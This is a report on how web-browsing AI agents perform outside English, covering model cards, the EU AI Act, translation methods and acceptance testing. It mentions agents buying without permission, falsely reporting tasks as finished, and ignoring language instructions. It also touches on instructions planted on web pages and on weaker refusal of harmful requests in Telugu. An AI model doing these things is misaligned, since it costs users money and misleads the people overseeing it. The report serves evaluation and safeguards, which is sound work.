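Neither Fara card includes results in any language other than English. Besides the Online-Mind2Web score, Microsoft reports success rates for Fara1.5-4B of 80.8% on WebVoyager and 27.4% on WebTailBench, two other sets of web tasks. It does not break down any of the three results by language.

The Fara card gives no figure for how much worse quality is on non-English content. The agent could lose a few of its successes or most of them, and both happened on the matched websites in *LoWAgent*. The difference would matter to someone deciding whether to use Fara in Portuguese. A Portuguese score alone would also be hard to interpret. In English, Fara's success rate on WebVoyager is nearly three times its rate on WebTailBench, so 50% in Portuguese could be good or bad, depending on the tasks.

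AWS reports that Nova Act blocked 96.4% of a private set of prompts asking for unsafe activities, such as fraud or help with making weapons, and 99.5% of another private set asking for content based on stereotypes. AWS doesn't break down either figure by language or give the number of prompts.

Without a breakdown, the 96.4% is compatible with almost any blocking rate in Portuguese. If a share p of the prompts were in other languages, then

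overall rate = (1 − p) × rate in English + p × rate in other languages

If every prompt was in English, Nova Act's overall block rate of 96.4% does not measure its performance in other languages. If 2% of the prompts were in other languages, Nova Act could have blocked none of them and still reached 96.4% by blocking 98.4% of the English ones. This example is hypothetical, but a large drop outside English would not be surprising, because in the joint government test the larger model refused less than half as many harmful requests in Telugu as in English.

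Also, the blocking rate is for harmful commands, and buying the bus ticket wouldn't have involved any. The danger in that task is an unwanted purchase or an instruction planted on the page. AWS trained Nova Act to resist planted instructions but can't guarantee it will resist all of them, and the card gives no success rate for such attacks in any language.

Google warns on its help page for auto browse that Gemini might click the wrong button, buy something without permission, or report that it has finished a task when it hasn't. The page doesn't give the rates of these errors in English or any other language. The list of 51 languages isn't evidence of quality, because a company may offer an assistant in a language for many reasons besides test results.

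### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act comes closest of these documents to making language performance a legal duty, but the relevant requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, and most browsing isn't high-risk.

Three of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are relevant to language. Article 10 requires the data used for training, validation and testing to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. This requirement doesn't mention language, but a system trained and tested only in English would have trouble meeting it if the system were intended for use in Portugal. English-only fine-tuning wouldn't automatically break the rule. A developer could argue that the base model had learned Portuguese and that tests on Portuguese data showed the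 finished system worked.

Article 13 requires the system to come with clear instructions that the organisations using it can understand. The instructions must describe its intended purpose, its accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for the specific groups of people it is meant for. An "English-only" label alone would probably not be enough for a system sold for use in Portugal.

Article 15 of the Act requires a level of accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose, and the developer must declare that level in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum success rate and doesn't require equal accuracy in every language.

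These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates.

The listed uses include selecting job applicants, judging creditworthiness, deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and some work by police and border authorities. They don't include buying a shirt or a bus ticket. Whether a use is covered depends largely on whom the agent is working for. The same model could fill in a job application for a user, which isn't selecting candidates, or open and rank applications for an employer, which very likely falls under the Act's strictest rules.

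The AWS service card gives an example close to this line, in which Nova Act submits employees' applications for health benefits and passes cases with missing data to human resources. Filling in the form is clerical work, but the use would be high-risk if a public authority had the agent decide who was entitled to the benefits.

A developer's stated limits have some legal force under the EU AI Act, which determines a system's intended purpose partly from the developer's instructions and sales material. Microsoft lists decisions that affect legal status, housing, employment or credit as out of scope for Fara1.5-4B, which helps keep the model's intended purpose outside the high-risk category. If a company in Lisbon nevertheless turned Fara into a tool for ranking job applicants, the Act would treat that company as the provider, and the company would have to meet the duties on data, instructions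 and accuracy. The Act exempts much open-source software, but not software put to a high-risk use. The MIT licence would let the company use Fara in Portuguese, but the company would still have to show that it had suitable data for doing so.

Microsoft's card also gives a contact address for enquiries under the Act and names a representative in Ireland. These details may relate to the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, so they don't imply that Microsoft considers Fara high-risk.

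### For and against a cautious limit

A developer that has trained and tested an agent only in English has good reason to limit its promises to English. English-only tuning left SpiritSight much weaker on Chinese pages than on English ones, and a mistake at a checkout can cost money. Testing properly in another language also takes people who speak it, and even the joint government test, with nine teams, had trouble with translation and grading. A small research group that releases a free model can't reasonably be expected to do this for 200 languages, and admitting that is better than letting people assume the agent works in every language.

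A warning protects only the people who see it. Fara's card is addressed to developers, and somebody who uses a shopping assistant built on Fara may never learn that the card exists. Google's restrictions apply whether or not users know about them, but they are a poor way to address language limits because they exclude English speakers in Ireland and let Americans use the agent on pages in any language.

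An English-only limit most hurts people who don't read English. An agent that took commands in Portuguese and operated English websites would be convenient for someone who reads both languages, but it could let someone who reads only Portuguese use sites they otherwise couldn't. The limit may also prolong itself, because if few people use an agent in Portuguese, the developer gets few reports of how it fails in that language and has little reason to collect the data that would justify removing the limit.

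An English-only label also groups all other languages together, although agents usually have much less trouble with widely used European languages than with others. It would be more useful to report results for each language, with separate results for commands and pages. If a developer has tested English commands on Portuguese websites but not Portuguese commands, they could say so in one more line of the card, which would help the user with the bus ticket.

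## How can an agent be tested and adapted for another language?

A developer can adapt an agent to another language by translating what it reads, having it reason in English, or training it on examples in that language. Translation helps mainly when the model is weak in the language, and it can make a stronger model perform worse. None of these methods is reliable enough for the developer to skip testing. With 100 tasks per language, even a real gap of 10 points between languages can be hard to confirm.

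### A shop in fourteen languages

*X-WebAgentBench* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of adapting an agent without training it. The benchmark is WebShop, a simulated English-language shop, translated into Chinese, French, Spanish, German, Greek, Bulgarian, Russian, Turkish, Arabic, Vietnamese, Thai, Hindi, Swahili and Urdu. Each language has 200 requests (2,800 in total), such as one for a large yellow coat below a certain price. For each request, the agent searches among an average of 211 products and buys one.

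The researchers translated the requests with Google Translate and the product pages with GPT-4, because each was more accurate at that task in a trial. They kept only translations that GPT-4 rated at least 8 out of 10, and people rechecked samples.

They ran each model in four ways:

- The agent read and acted in the shop's language.
- Google Translate put the shop into English before the agent read it.
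- The model translated the shop into English itself.
- The model first explained the original page in English, then chose an action in the shop's language.

The table shows the average score over the 14 languages, out of 100. An agent gets partial credit for a product that meets some of the requirements.

| Model | Shop's language | Google Translate | Own translation | Reasoning in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
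| Mistral-7B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 4.7 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.1 | 18.8 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.5 | 22.7 | 22.6 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.1 | 29.0 | 22.1 | 37.9 |

Google Translate helped the three small models and hurt the two larger ones. Having each model do its own translation hurt all five. Reasoning in English helped GPT-3.5 by 3.3 points and GPT-4o by 0.8, but left Llama3-8B almost unable to buy anything.

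The averages don't show how much the effect varied between languages. Google Translate raised Qwen2-7B's score from 10.1 to 23.4 in German but lowered it from 27.6 to 21.4 in Chinese, which the model already handled fairly well. GPT-4o's score fell from 41.3 to 2.2 in Arabic and from 34.2 to 2.3 in Urdu. Without those two languages, its average loss would be 3.5 points instead of 8.1. Wang and colleagues don't explain these drops. GPT-3.5 scored 14.7 on the translated Arabic shop, so the shop was at least usable.

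The test may have put reasoning in English at a disadvantage, because agents using that method saw only their previous action, while the others could read their full history. GPT-4o still improved in 11 of the 14 languages, though only slightly in some. Its average gain was small partly because it lost 15.9 points in Chinese.

Changing the agent's design made more difference than translation. In six of the languages, GPT-3.5 averaged 25.6 when it worked directly in the shop's language and 42.6 with BOLAA, a design that divides the work among several agents. However, BOLAA also received worked examples in the local language. A larger model helped too. On the same six languages, Llama 3.1 scored 18.4 with 8 billion parameters and 45.4 with 405 billion.

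In about three quarters of its 1,629 failures, GPT-3.5 gave no action, clicked a button that wasn't on the page, or used a command that the page didn't allow. Ordinary software can detect each of these mistakes and ask the model to try again.

Wang and colleagues also report that agents in other languages lag more than 20% behind English, but they took the English score from another paper's test. Their own results are therefore better evidence of which method works than of the size of the gap. All five models are also old.

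### Translating the command

Translating the command into English makes the most sense when the website is in English. Hofman and colleagues tested roughly this case and found that translation recovered about half of the lost success. On a Spanish site, the agent would have to translate its search terms back into Spanish.

It may be better to translate the command into the language of the page. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o translate their English commands for the Mac, so their comparison is in effect a small test of this. OpenAI's agent did a few points better with the translated command on all four non-English interfaces. Translating the command takes little effort, so it is worth trying on websites too.

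A translator can lose a detail that the agent can't recover. In one example from *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), a model reasoning in English turned "two letters to each of them" into two letters in total. The same mistake on a shopping site could halve an order. Translating names is also risky, because a delivery meant for "Calle Mayor" won't arrive if the address is changed to "Main Street". Developers can reduce this risk by replacing names, addresses and discount codes with placeholders before translation and restoring them afterwards.

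Some requests also depend on local context. On the culturally specific tasks in *CulturALL* (2026), translating the prompts into English lowered accuracy by 8.08%, to 36.40%. The tasks didn't involve agents, but a request for an agent to find a suitable wedding gift could also lose meaning in translation.

### Translating the page

When software translates the whole page into English, the agent may choose a label that doesn't exist on the original page. The software then has to match the English label to the right button, which fails if two buttons have the same translation. Wang and colleagues note that this could happen with trousers and shorts, for example, because Chinese often uses one term for both.

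Numbering the links and forms, as Monjur and colleagues do, avoids this problem. Translating form values can also cause errors, because a site whose menu uses "Masculino" may reject "Male". The safest approach is probably to show the agent the translation next to the original text and leave prices, product codes and form values unchanged.

Screenshots are harder to translate because a longer label can push other elements down or onto a new line. An agent that reads a translated screenshot but clicks on the original page may therefore click in the wrong place. The browser should take the screenshot and click on the same version of the page.

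Translation might also make attacks more effective, by letting the agent understand planted instructions that it would otherwise have missed.

### Reasoning in English on the original page

Letting the agent reason in English leaves the original page unchanged, and several results from 2026 support this approach. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark of Southeast Asian languages, models generally reasoned more accurately in English than in the language of the question. English helped most with low-resource languages, and the strongest models needed it less.

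*Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) used this approach to train a tool-using agent. The researchers first translated 30% of the English reasoning examples into Korean, but this brought little improvement. They then collected 20,000 Korean prompts and trained the model to reason about them in English and answer in Korean.

Many agents already work through English. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave models the same tasks in up to 41 languages, with a small set of tools that included translation. Translation was the most-used tool on all five public benchmarks they adapted. Even when a task was in the Hindi script, about 99% of the characters in the models' reasoning were basic Latin. The models complied less than 1% of the time when told to stop going through English.

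The agents in Wang and colleagues' shop, by contrast, never used the page-translation tool they were offered. The models were older, and they were shopping instead of answering questions about texts. Mukherjee and colleagues also recorded tool calls without carrying them out, so their results don't show whether the translations helped. A developer can't assume that an agent will use a translation tool or that it will ignore one, and needs to look at the agent's attempts.

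The main risk of reasoning in English is that the agent also types in English, as in the Spanish food order that Chauhan and colleagues describe. Translating text back from English can also cause errors. In *Translating the Translator*, Agrawal (2026) had two copies of a small model communicate in English and translated the final answer back. Exact matches with the correct answer fell by 13.0 points in Spanish and 30.6 in Hindi. That measure counts a harmless paraphrase as wrong, but some search boxes also require exact wording.

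No method is best for every model and language. *No One Fits All* (2026) trained a system to choose between translating a prompt and using the original. The better choice depended on translation quality, how much text exists in the language, and features of the response.

### Training on another language

Training can fix problems that prompting doesn't. Huang and colleagues doubled the step success rate on Chinese pages by adding Chinese training data. Training on multilingual data has also improved tool calling.

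Chauhan and colleagues found that training a model on even one additional language can improve its tool calls in others. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on Spanish tool calls, using only cases where the language of the values mattered. The share of Spanish calls with all text values in the user's language rose from 52.3% to 79.1%. On a harder test in Italian, Dutch and French, none of which were in the training data, the average rose from 45.6% to 57.9%. However, the model's score on English maths problems fell from 70.8% to 62.2%. A developer who trains an agent on Portuguese should therefore repeat the English tests afterwards.

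### Limits outside the model

The business that offers the agent to users can also restrict where the agent works. It should enforce these limits in software, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that a model may ignore an instruction about language.

The simplest way to limit an agent is to block every site that isn't on an approved list. For the bus ticket to Paraty, the list would need to include the sites of the bus company and its payment provider. But the same address can show English or Portuguese depending on the visitor's location, so the deployer should specify which languages each site is approved for.

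This requires software that detects the language of a page. Many sites declare it in their code with a tag such as "pt-BR", but the tag can be missing or wrong, so the software should also check the visible text. Detection is hardest on pages that mix languages or have few words, which may include a checkout page with three fields and a button. If the software is unsure, it should treat the page as unapproved and stop.

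The third limit is that the agent must hand over to a person before any irreversible action. The software can hold back the request that submits an order, or keep the card details where the agent can't reach them. Both methods work even if the model doesn't recognise "Finalizar compra" ("Complete purchase"). The person should see the price, date and refund terms in the original and in translation.

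A rule based on the steps an agent takes in English may not work in other languages. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how similar an agent's steps were for the same task:

retention = similarity between languages / similarity between two runs in one language

For four fairly large models, set to choose the most probable token each time, retention was 71% to 73%. Even these figures are too high, because unrelated tasks also produce fairly similar steps. Correcting for that similarity divides them by about five. An agent that skips the "review basket" step in Portuguese would never trigger a deployer's rule that requires approval after that step.

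None of the multilingual benchmarks discussed so far tests site lists, language detection or enforced handovers. A deployer can test the first two without an agent. It can test the site list by trying forbidden addresses, and the language detector by running it on saved pages from the approved sites, especially checkout pages. To test the handover, the deployer can tell the agent to buy immediately and check whether any order gets through.

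### Preparing an acceptance test

An acceptance test is a test that an agent must pass before a deployer puts it into use. Suppose a shop has English and Portuguese versions of its website and wants to know whether an agent can use both. The shop prepares 100 tasks, including searches, purchases, forms and a few impossible requests. Fluent speakers check the tasks and stored answers in each language to catch mistakes like the lion cub error that Kim and colleagues found.

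Grading should rely on the shop's records rather than the agent's claim that it finished. Monjur and colleagues also check that the agent changed nothing else, so an agent that orders the right shirt and an unwanted hat fails. When the task is to answer a question, they reject an answer that gives a wrong alternative along with the right one.

The grading program also needs testing. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports a serious grading error in tests of agents in English and Chinese on a customer-service benchmark. To work out what the database should look like, the grader carried out the correct solution in the agent's own database and didn't undo it. When Chen's software graded the attempt again, it found the correct solution there, even if the agent had failed. Fixing this lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the top-scoring agent dropped to third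 of four.

Chen recommends testing the grading on attempts whose correct grade is already known. An agent that does nothing must fail. The reference solution must pass, and so must an acceptable variant, such as "29,90" for 29.90.

People should also read a sample of the failures. Caciolai and colleagues had linguists separate the agent's mistakes from faulty translations and unfair grading. In some cases, the grader had rejected correct content in another language but accepted the same content in English.

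### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose the agent completes 80% of tasks in English and 70% in Portuguese. If the two languages have different tasks, with n in each, the approximate 95% interval for the gap is

gap ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With 100 tasks per language, this is 10 ± 12 points, or about −2 to 22. The agent could be slightly better in Portuguese or much worse. With 450 tasks per language, the interval narrows to about 4 to 16.

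Using the same tasks in both languages gives a more precise answer from fewer tasks, because a hard task is hard in both. Suppose the agent completes 66 of 100 tasks in both languages and fails 16 in both. It fails 14 only in Portuguese and 4 only in English. The success rates are still 80% and 70%, but only the 18 tasks with different outcomes affect the gap. If b is the number that failed only in Portuguese and c the number that failed only in English, the interval is

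(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

This gives 10 ± 8 points, or about 2 to 18. The test is now reasonable evidence that the agent does worse in Portuguese, but the size of the gap is still uncertain.

Running each task three times is useful because agents are inconsistent, but the sample is still 100 tasks, not 300. Chen therefore averages the differences within each task before calculating the interval from those averages.

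### Testing the four combinations

The deployer should run the same 100 tasks with each combination of command language and page language, and reset the shop between attempts. Existing tests leave out some combinations. Yang and colleagues tested nine of their 25 pairings, and none of the nine had a non-English command on an English interface. *WindowsWorld* varied the command language but had an interface in only one language.

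These results are invented to show how to read such a test.

| Command | Page | Tasks completed | Gap from English on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 80 | – |
| Portuguese | English | 77 | 3 points |
| English | Portuguese | 68 | 12 points |
| Portuguese | Portuguese | 70 | 10 points |

Most of the loss here comes from the page being in Portuguese. The all-Portuguese version is 10 points behind English, less than the 15 points the two separate losses add up to. The agent may benefit from not having to translate between the command and the page, but a five-point difference is too small to be sure of this with 100 tasks.

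The pattern may not hold on another site. For one agent, Chen found that translating the policy, tool descriptions and error messages into Chinese raised success on shop tasks by 5.6 points, with an interval of about 0.5 to 10.7. Chen tested the user's language separately and found that its effect changed direction between shop and airline tasks.

### Testing whether the agent stops

Success rates don't show whether an agent asks before it spends money, so the deployer needs separate trials for each combination. These trials should start just before a critical point, without the user's approval for the next step. A trial counts only if the agent reaches that point, because an agent that gets lost earlier hasn't shown caution. Other trials should include approval, to check that the agent doesn't stop every time.

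Suppose the agent stops for approval whenever it should in 60 trials. If its true rate of missed stops is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so the test can't rule out a rate of about 5%. At that rate, the agent would make about 50 of every 1,000 purchases without approval. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss. The trials should cover different pages and kinds of action, because testing the same button 300 times provides little evidence about how the agent handles others.

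### Full use, supervised use or none

There is no standard pass mark, so the deployer has to choose one before seeing the results. For a shopping agent, these would be reasonable:

| Decision | Required result |
|---|---|
| Full use | The whole 95% interval for the gap is below 10 points, and the agent misses no stops in 300 trials |
| Supervised use | The agent completes at least half of the tasks, and software holds every irreversible action until someone who reads the page approves it |
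| No use | Anything else |

The agent must also work well enough in English, because a small gap between the two languages does not justify using a poor agent. In full use, the agent still asks the user at critical points, but the deployer now trusts it to recognise them.

In the example, the all-Portuguese version doesn't qualify for full use, because its gap could be as large as 18 points. More testing probably wouldn't change that, since the interval would still reach 16 points if the success rates stayed the same with 450 separate tasks per language.

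An agent given Portuguese commands on English pages could qualify. Suppose 7 tasks failed only with the Portuguese command and 4 only with the English one. The interval for the difference in failure rate is then about −3 to 9 points, which is within the limit. But 60 trials without a missed stop wouldn't be enough, so the deployer should keep supervising this version until it has completed about 300 without one.

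The agent has nearly the same success rate with English commands on Portuguese pages as when both are in Portuguese, but the deployer may decide differently about whether to offer it. A user who doesn't read Portuguese can't check an order before approving it, so the deployer would have to provide someone who can or not offer the agent for those pages.
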